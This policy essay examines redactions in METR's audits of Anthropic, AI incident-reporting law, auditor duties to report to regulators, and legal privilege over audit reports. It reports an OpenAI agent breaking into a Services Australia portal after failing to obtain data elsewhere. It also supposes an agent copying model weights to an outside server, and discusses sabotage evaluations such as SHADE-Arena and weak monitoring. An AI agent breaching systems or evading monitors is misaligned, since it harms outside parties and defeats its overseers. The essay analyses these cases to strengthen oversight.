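Marking each removal where it occurs stops a company from cutting text silently. In the invented audit of an AI agent's monitor, the head of product delayed repairing a fault reported in March until after the June release. If the company deleted the part about the head of product and closed the gap, readers would have no sign that anything was missing. A black bar in its place would prompt them to ask what happened between March and June. But they still couldn't see what was under the bar, and they couldn't tell whether the company had made other cuts without marking them or had quietly softened a sentence.

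When a company states its reason for a redaction, readers can check whether that reason fits the surrounding text. If a passage about a manager's delay has a redaction labeled "cybersecurity", a reader may question the connection. This check exposes careless excuses but not plausible ones such as "trade secret", which a company could claim almost anywhere.

An outsider who reads both the full and public versions can catch a false label, an unmarked cut or a cut that changes the conclusion. But comparing them won't reveal whether the company's full version is wrong or incomplete.

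The outsider's knowledge helps other readers only if it is published in a redaction statement, which is an auditor's account of what the company removed and whether it mattered to the conclusions. A good statement gives the number of cuts, their general subject and the conclusions that depend on the removed text. It should also disclose whether the removed text makes the company look better or worse than the public text does, because this usually reveals very little. Readers still have to trust the statement, and a company that controls the redactions may also limit how precisely the auditor can describe them.

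Keeping the full text makes it riskier to lie about a redaction, because an investigator may compare the two versions years later. California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish under the law to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as those same concerns permit, describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it. But SB 53 covers documents that developers write about themselves, and no outsider has to read both versions at publication, so a false explanation could stand for years unless an official had some reason to look.

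A company could also alter the stored copy before anyone asked for it. An easy way to rule this out is to publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on the same day as the redacted version. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the text, and changing one word of the stored copy would produce a different hash.

### METR's four criteria

METR first commented on Anthropic's redactions in October 2025, in its review of the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR judged them by their scope, justification, balance and materiality. It applied the same criteria to Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the text that Anthropic shared on March 3, and METR came to the same view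 of the redactions in a separate review of the February 11 version.

| Criterion | Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove? | Small passages about training methods, filtering of training data, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification: does METR accept the stated reasons? | Yes, for both misuse and commercial sensitivity | Mostly, with quibbles about two labels |
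| Balance: do the cuts respect the public's interest in transparency as well as Anthropic's own interests? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality: did the hidden content matter to METR's assessment? | Yes, in two cases | Not much |

Both material redactions in 2025 concerned how similar one model was to another. Anthropic removed its estimate of how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. The estimate mattered because a modest increase makes a sudden leap in ability less likely. Anthropic also removed details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which readers needed to judge whether the report's conclusion applied to both. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the specifics but recommended that it summarize them. In the final version, Anthropic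 disclosed that it had shared the estimate with METR, along with some details of the difference between the two models.

This was a sensible compromise, but it gave readers less assurance than it may seem to. Readers had to trust METR that the redacted number supported the claim, and METR had to trust Anthropic that the number was right because it could not verify the estimate of effective compute.

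METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked its redactions where they occurred, which an ordinary reader could not have checked. In the Opus 4.6 report, each of the five redactions had a footnote giving a reason. Anthropic labeled four of them "intellectual property protection", but METR noted that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labeled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. These complaints are small, but they are some evidence that METR had compared the labels with the hidden text and was willing to disagree in public.

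### Evidence that was never in the report

The four criteria apply only to text that a company has removed from a report, not to evidence it never included. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published each piece of information it shared privately, and some of that information was important.

For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that people had given those a basic check. METR used this and other private information about the scan to downgrade one of its objections from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The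 model had probably done worse on the test than Anthropic reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

Even someone with the unredacted Opus 4.6 report would not have known about either problem. METR handled this well by flagging where private answers had changed its mind. A less careful reviewer could drop an objection without readers ever learning of it.

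Anthropic's February 2026 risk report raised a similar difficulty. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a separate non-public document from Anthropic that contained an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions in a staff survey. When evidence is kept in a separate document, the published report has no black bars to show readers where it was left out.

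Readers also can't see what was edited before a report was published. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and drafted a summary for Anthropic's own document about the model. METR (2026) disclosed in a note at the top of the summary that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and that METR approved the final text. Readers therefore know that Anthropic could change the text, but they can't tell whether any edits were minor or changed METR's criticisms.

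METR's review of October 20, 2026, is the clearest case in which withheld evidence counted against the company. It covered the part of Anthropic's August risk report about misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

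Someone who had read only Anthropic's public report could have reached the same conclusion as METR and still trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would be more serious with more capable models, because limited capabilities would no longer keep them safe. Auditors should therefore ask whether a redaction affects the reasons for a conclusion, even if it leaves the conclusion unchanged. Here, METR corrected the impression by disclosing whether the examples raised or lowered confidence in the monitoring, without publishing the examples themselves.

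### The November 2026 assessment

Anthropic made its most consequential redactions in METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's own research, published on November 5. The work took just over 11 weeks, ending on October 29, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared training metrics and forecasts for a future model, as METR describes in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

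Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

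Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

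The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

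METR relied on much more than this index. In its redaction statement, METR wrote that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. As Brinsa quotes it, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

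Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". The motive could be commercial or about safety. If rivals learned how Anthropic was speeding up, the company would lose part of its lead and the whole industry would move faster, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly warned against in September. Both motives would lead Anthropic to remove the same passages, so an outsider can't tell from the redactions which mattered more. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, whereas in 2025 it had explicitly agreed with Anthropic's reasons.

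### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also exposed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

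The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

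METR was right about this. The public wording was true of Anthropic's best estimate, and the company had some reason to think that even this estimate was high. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.5, and nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Labeling the redaction would not have helped, because the misleading sentence was one that Anthropic left in.

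The difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. "Less than two" suggests that the company is still below the threshold, while "roughly two" leaves open whether it has reached it.

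METR published its review of this part of the August report on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this nearly three months after reading that the factor was below two. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

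### What a reader may infer from a free conclusion

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, so "about twice as fast" is presumably what most of its team believed after seeing all the evidence. If the hidden evidence had pointed to four times as fast, METR could have published that figure. A reader who trusts METR can therefore assume that the hidden evidence is roughly consistent with the headline, but not that it is strong.

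Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That reading is only partly convincing. METR did find much of the hidden evidence more informative than what it published, but it also wrote that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Its final range of 1.3 to 3 is hardly narrower than the range of 1.1 to 2.9 from the benchmark analysis alone. The two ranges measure somewhat different things, but METR would probably have given a narrower range if the hidden evidence had been conclusive.

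Some of METR's conclusions also deserve more trust than others. Outsiders can argue about the estimate of the overall pace, because METR published the benchmark trend and its weaknesses. They have less basis for assessing the estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, because METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI are redacted, as Cotra points out. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz lists this as another central conclusion and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The question matters a great deal for forecasts, but the public has to rely mostly on METR's judgment.

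Cotra's estimate is an example of how much can depend on the missing evidence. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and used the public version to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. In a simple form of the argument, half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since the average of one and three is two. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so Cotra assumes the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the speedup in their labor. Researchers would therefore have to work nine times as fast to make discoveries three times as fast.

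In the same model, METR's low figure of 1.3 would require methods to improve 1.6 times as fast and researchers to work only about 2.6 times as fast. METR's high figure of 3 would require researchers to work 25 times as fast. An AI that produced the smaller speedup would be a very useful tool, but one that produced the larger might be close to replacing researchers. Cotra settles on roughly ten times for today, partly because later discoveries take more work, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold speedup Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Brinsa writes that METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Outsiders can't use the redacted measures to judge which end of the range is closer to the truth.

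Readers also have to consider the motives of those vouching for the report. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes its conclusion somewhat more credible, because people tend to be more careful with evidence that contradicts their expectations. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his agreement adds little because Anthropic had supplied the evidence. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may have liked to hear that its models were improving faster.

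Anthropic let METR publish the finding that the company's own progress has doubled and that AI is probably the main cause. That is the most uncomfortable finding for a company that warns about runaway AI progress, so the redactions don't necessarily mean that Anthropic hid something embarrassing.

### A second reader

An obvious way to avoid relying on a single reader is to add a second. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, gave Anthropic a week to provide the full assessment or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White gave one general reason for all the redactions, which was that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers.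 But White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would read it in confidence. His argument is strong because Anthropic's stated worry is about other AI developers, and the committee doesn't build models. If Anthropic objects that every extra copy might leak, it could let a few members and a technical adviser read the report in its own offices, as auditors sometimes do with sensitive material.

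Mowshowitz accepts heavy redaction if there would have been no assessment without it, but thinks the US Congress should want to see the full report, along with everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject. He endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators would need expert help to interpret the training data. But even if they published none of it, they could tell the public whether METR's account was fair and whether Anthropic's reason for the redactions was genuine.

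METR's access was voluntary, and developers may hesitate to help evaluators write candid reports if Congress can subpoena those reports. The risk is smaller if Congress also asks for a developer's own records, because the developer could not then protect itself by refusing to be audited.

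## When must an auditor go straight to the regulator?

Byrne's committee had to ask Anthropic for METR's full assessment. In finance, some auditors must alert the authorities without being asked, and their clients cannot forbid it. The main AI laws require the developer, rather than the auditor, to report.

An auditor's reporting duty is easy to confuse with two other kinds of rule. It requires an outside auditor to tell the government what it found, even if the client objects. An incident-reporting duty requires a company to tell the government that something has gone wrong. Whistleblower protection bars an employer from punishing an employee who decides to report. All three concern urgent problems, unlike the routine filings that regulators receive on a schedule.

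### What AI laws require today

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat to the public, according to the think tank Brookings. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the duty covers all frontier developers, not only the large ones. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some hiring tools, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

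| Rule | Who must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
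| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's developer | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds of incident under New York's law: unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury; a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. California's list is nearly the same. Most audit findings are dangers that have not hurt anyone yet, such as a monitor that skips some checks, so a developer can obey both laws without ever reporting them.

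In the EU, the closest thing to an auditor's duty to report to the regulator applies to notified bodies, organizations that governments designate to check certain products before sale. Under the AI Act, they examine some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. They must tell the national authority that supervises them which certificates they have issued, refused, restricted, suspended or withdrawn. If a certified system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can give the provider a deadline to fix it, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate only if the provider fails to do so. The authority may therefore not hear about a fault that the provider fixes in time. Frontier models do not go through notified bodies.

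SB 53 also protects employees who tell a regulator or their employer about a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But it covers only those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover an auditor's staff, because they work for someone else. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader and can cover people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, which might include an auditor's employees.

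Even broad protection for individuals is a poor substitute for a duty on the audit firm, because each employee must decide alone whether to risk their career. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so an audit firm could use that channel, but SB 53 does not expressly release the firm from a nondisclosure agreement with its client.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how delays can arise. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)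 uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after searching billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

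The government therefore received no warning for 83 days. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days, and knew about it for at least 29 without telling the agency. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*).

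If the reporting periods had started on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 15 under New York's 72-hour limit and by August 27 under California's 15-day limit. But New York's law was not yet in force, the breach injured nobody, and under both laws reports go to state officials in the United States. The EU's code of practice comes closer to covering the breach, because it has a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), warns that the European duty also has key limitations and gives the Australian breach as an example of the risks of underreporting. LawAI wants regulators to interpret the duty in light of its purpose so that such incidents are reported.

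An auditor with access to OpenAI's incident records could have seen the entry in August. If it also had a duty to report, it could have spared Australia most of the 29-day wait. It could have shortened the first 54 days, when nobody had noticed the breach, only by searching the agents' logs itself.

### How Section 10A works

Financial auditors in the United States have had a duty to report certain illegal acts since Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It applies to the audits of listed companies and works in steps:

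1. The auditor comes across information that the company may have broken the law. It decides whether a violation is likely and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. Unless the violation is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor reports its conclusions to the full board if three conditions hold. The violation has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to justify either a departure from the standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
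4. The company has one business day after the board receives that report to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor has not received the copy by then, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but resigning does not release it from this duty.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday, and an auditor that has heard nothing must do so by Wednesday. The steps before the report have no fixed deadline, so a company that keeps promising to act can delay the report for a long time. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over what it says in the report.

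Auditors and companies have seldom reached the last steps. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the duty in 2003 and counted only about 30 reports to the SEC in more than seven years, a period that included the Enron and WorldCom frauds. It also counted more than 900 announcements between 1997 and mid-2002 by companies correcting their accounts because of irregularities. The number of reports looks low by comparison, even though many of those corrections involved no crime.

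One explanation is that the duty works as a threat. A board that knows the auditor will go to the SEC has a strong reason to deal with the violation first, and then no report is due. Another is that an auditor who reports a client will probably lose it, and the three conditions in step 3 leave many ways to conclude that no report is necessary. Counting reports can't show which explanation is right, because reports would be rare either way. For AI, a regulator could find out by also requiring auditors to state each year how many serious problems they had raised with boards and how many the companies had fixed.

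### BCCI and the duty of bank auditors

Britain and the EU give bank auditors a stricter duty, which goes back to the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Regulators in several countries shut BCCI down in July 1991 after an enormous fraud. British law already allowed a bank's auditors to pass information to the Bank of England without breaching confidentiality, but did not require it. In 1992, an official inquiry led by the judge Thomas Bingham recommended making this a duty. Britain did so in 1994, and the EU followed with a directive in 1995.

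Under the current EU directive on banks, an auditor must promptly report to the regulator any fact that could amount to a material breach of the rules, threaten the bank's ability to keep operating, or lead the auditor to refuse to approve the accounts or express reservations about them. The auditor must inform the bank's management at the same time, unless there are compelling reasons not to. An auditor that reports in good faith does not breach its contract and cannot be held liable. Unlike an American auditor under Section 10A, it does not have to wait to see whether the bank fixes the problem. The British rule is similar and applies when the auditor reasonably believes that the information may be of material significance to the regulator.

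A lower threshold has not guaranteed that auditors speak up. After the 2008 financial crisis, a House of Lords committee accused bank auditors and regulators of dereliction of duty for meeting so rarely as the crisis approached.

In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority fined PwC £15 million, its first fine against an audit firm, for breaking a similar duty that covers other financial companies. While auditing the investment company London Capital & Finance, PwC suspected that the company might be involved in fraud. PwC eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate and approved them without telling the regulator of its suspicion. The company later collapsed, owing money to more than 11,000 investors. This mistake is easy to make because an auditor naturally treats a suspicion as closed once it has an answer, but the regulator might have known something that made PwC's answer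 less convincing.

### Designing a duty for AI auditors

The first choice is what should trigger a report. Section 10A uses illegal acts, which would work badly for AI because much dangerous behavior by a developer breaks no specific law. The state laws mostly require a report only after death or injury, which is too late for an auditor whose purpose is to find problems before they cause harm. A better trigger would be an ongoing, serious danger to people outside the company, or evidence that the company has misled the government about such a danger. A disagreement about whether a benchmark measures the right thing should not qualify, because a regulator who receives too many minor reports will soon stop reading them.

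The second choice is whether the auditor tells the company before the regulator. Suppose an auditor checking the logs of a developer's internal agents finds on a Monday that, three weeks earlier, an agent copied the weights of an unreleased model to a rented server outside the company. The developer's security team saw the alert and closed it as a test. The server is still online, and by Wednesday the auditor has confirmed that the files are the real weights.

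Under a design based on Section 10A, the auditor tells management and the board's safety committee on Wednesday. Management promises to shut down the server by Friday. If it does, the auditor has no duty to go further, and the government never learns that the weights were exposed for nearly four weeks. If it doesn't, the auditor reports formally to the board the following Monday. The company must then notify the agency by Tuesday. If it fails to, the auditor must do so by Wednesday, nine days after the discovery.

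Under a design based on European bank audits, the auditor tells the agency and the board at the same time, on the first Wednesday. The agency can then order the developer to keep its logs, and it can ask the hosting company whether anyone else downloaded the files. The agency hears a week earlier than in the slow version of the other design, and it hears even if management acts quickly.

The direct design is faster, but it is worse when the auditor is wrong. If the rented server turns out to belong to the developer's own subsidiary, the agency has opened an investigation into something a manager could have explained in an afternoon. Suppose auditors raise 40 such alarms in a year, 10 of them false, and companies promptly repair 24 of the 30 real problems. With the company-first design, the agency hears only about the 6 real problems that were not promptly repaired. With the direct design,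 it hears about all 40 alarms, including the 10 false ones, which waste its time, and the 24 repaired cases, from which it might learn something.

An agency with a small staff might prefer the 6. But if weights have been stolen or an agent is attacking outsiders, a week's delay can make the damage permanent, and the managers who would be warned first may be the ones who ignored the alert. It therefore seems best to require auditors to report directly to the regulator when a danger could get worse within days or involves senior managers, and to let them tell the company first about everything else.

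Auditors also need protection from claims for breach of contract. Any law should override nondisclosure agreements for reports made in good faith, including mistaken ones, because an auditor that can be sued for a false alarm will wait until it is certain. Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbors" for auditors and safety researchers, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, so a careless auditor could still be held liable.

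An agency that demands reports within 24 hours should also have someone on duty at night and at weekends, engineers who can understand the reports, and a way to warn foreign governments. OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half because it went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. In the United States, a developer may soon have to report to both California and New York. New York's new office can accept compliance with federal rules instead, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so a single federal recipient could remove at least some of this duplication. The EU's AI Act lets European regulators share information with their US counterparts, as LawAI points out.

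### Would companies show auditors less?

The main objection is that a company will hide its worst problems from an auditor who might report them. METR's experience makes this plausible, since METR already let companies withdraw without public notice and disputed few redactions to keep them cooperative.

The evidence from finance supports a duty to report where the law also requires the audit and guarantees access. Britain turned the auditor's right to report into a duty more than 30 years ago, and banks still share their books with auditors. But they have little choice, because a bank cannot operate without an audit, British company law gives auditors a right of access to the books at all times, and knowingly misleading an auditor is a crime. In the United States, auditors have made few reports under Section 10A, so most clients have never had much reason to fear one. This evidence hardly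 bears on voluntary AI audits, in which the developer can refuse a request or end the arrangement.

Some clients will mislead their auditor whatever the rules are. The Financial Conduct Authority found that London Capital & Finance had given PwC inaccurate and misleading information. A developer that intends to report its own incidents loses little if the auditor must report them too. A reporting duty mainly disadvantages developers that would have stayed silent, so the objection weakens as incident-reporting laws become broader.

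### Proposals for AI

Most proposals so far strengthen the developer's duty or the auditor's right to publish. An early version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee, but it required developers to report critical incidents. The final law dropped the audits. After the agent incidents of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports from AI companies were insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases.

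*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September. The embedded evaluators in that proposal, which Gyges criticized, would also "report incidents". Amodei committed Anthropic to this and called on governments to require it of other developers. An evaluator who is always present would be better placed than an annual auditor to notice something like the Medicare breach in time to act on it.

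The proposal's summary does not specify who would receive the incident reports, or whether evaluators would be required or only allowed to make them. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that evaluators "can also report incidents", but that no standards yet existed for how they should report their findings. Anthropic recommends legislation under which developers report critical safety incidents to the government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law.

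METR's published terms at Anthropic cover publication, not reports to a regulator, and they let Anthropic redact some material, such as customer data, that could be central to a report about a breach. Anthropic could fix this without waiting for a law by naming an agency in the contract and waiving confidentiality in advance for anything METR reports to that agency in good faith.

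## Can an audit report be used against the company in court?

A contract can keep an audit report from the public, but a court can still order the company to give the report to someone suing it. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other during discovery, a stage before trial. A company can refuse if a legal privilege covers the document, but it can lose that privilege (called waiver), for example by showing the document to outsiders. Disputes about technical reports are therefore mostly about why the company ordered the report and who has read it.

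### What a company can refuse to hand over

Suppose the hypothetical AI agent with the faulty monitor deletes a hospital's billing records, and the hospital sues the developer. In discovery, the hospital can request any relevant document that is not privileged, if the request is proportionate to the stakes. The audit report clearly qualifies, because the auditor found that some actions went unchecked and that a senior manager knew. Trade secrets seldom keep a report out of discovery, since a judge can limit access to the hospital's lawyers and experts. For the same reason, the hospital may still be able to see passages redacted from the public version.

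Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, but not the facts discussed in them. A developer can withhold an email asking its lawyer about a monitor, but an engineer who knows that the monitor failed has to admit it if asked under oath.

Work-product protection covers documents prepared because of an existing or expected lawsuit. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege, because a judge can override it if the other side needs the document badly enough. A company that claims either protection has to prove that it applies.

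Showing a lawyer's advice to an outside auditor usually waives attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost that protection by showing a document to its accountants at Deloitte, who were not its opponents in court and were expected to keep the document confidential. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the company redact confidential communications with lawyers from METR's reports, but if METR's staff have already read the advice, redacting it may not preserve the privilege.

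### Data-breach reports ordered through lawyers

After a data breach, companies often have a law firm hire the technical investigators, hoping that this will make the investigators' report privileged. Courts have rejected such privilege claims several times.

Capital One, a US bank, discovered in July 2019 that an intruder had accessed personal information on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. It hired a law firm the next day, and four days later the firm hired the security company Mandiant. When customers sued, the bank claimed that Mandiant's report was protected as work product. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020) describes the court's two-part test for that protection. A lawsuit must have been a real likelihood when the document was created, and the company must show that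 it would not have ordered essentially the same document without that prospect.

Capital One failed the second part. It already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services, and the law firm's agreement changed little except who directed the work and received the report. The bank paid from a budget for "business critical" expenses and only later reclassified the cost as legal. About 50 employees outside the legal department received the report, as did the board, regulators and the bank's accountants. The court treated this distribution as evidence of why the bank had wanted the report.

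Capital One objected that companies would stop hiring security firms in advance, or would bring in firms that did not know their systems. The court replied that companies could use different vendors, teams or scopes of work. Doing so is expensive, and a second team would have to learn the company's systems during an emergency.

In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), Guo Wengui sued his former law firm, Clark Hill, over a 2017 cyberattack that exposed his confidential information. Clark Hill claimed to have run two investigations, one by its usual security vendor to keep the business going and one by the consultants Duff & Phelps to help its outside lawyers. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the Duff & Phelps report privately and found little support for this account. There was no evidence that the usual vendor had produced any findings, and Clark Hill had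 stated that everything it understood about the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants. It had also shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI. Because the report included pages of advice on tightening security, the judge concluded that Clark Hill had wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice. The judge ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the report.

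A federal court in Pennsylvania reached the same result in July 2021 for Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores. The chain's lawyers had hired the firm Kroll to find out whether an intruder had stolen customers' data. A Rutter's representative testified that he had not expected a lawsuit at the time, which made it hard to argue that Kroll wrote its report because of one. The court also rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege, because Kroll had reported facts and had not helped the lawyers give advice.

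The retailer Target did better in 2015 because it had actually run two investigations. It handed over the results of the ordinary one and was able to withhold the results of the one that informed its lawyers, which did not focus on repairs.

Most independent AI audits would probably fail these tests. A company usually orders one to reassure customers, satisfy a regulator or find faults to fix, and would want it even if nobody ever sued. Illinois's annual audits are an even clearer case, because state law will require them from 2028 whether or not a lawsuit is likely.

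England applies a similar test. A lawsuit must be reasonably in prospect, and preparing for it must be the document's dominant purpose. In 2018 the Court of Appeal protected work by forensic accountants for the mining company ENRC because ENRC expected to be prosecuted. Without an expected lawsuit, an outside consultant's report is usually unprotected. Most EU countries give litigants much less access to each other's documents than the United States does. That is changing for claims over defective products, including software. A new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case.

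### Workday's bias tests

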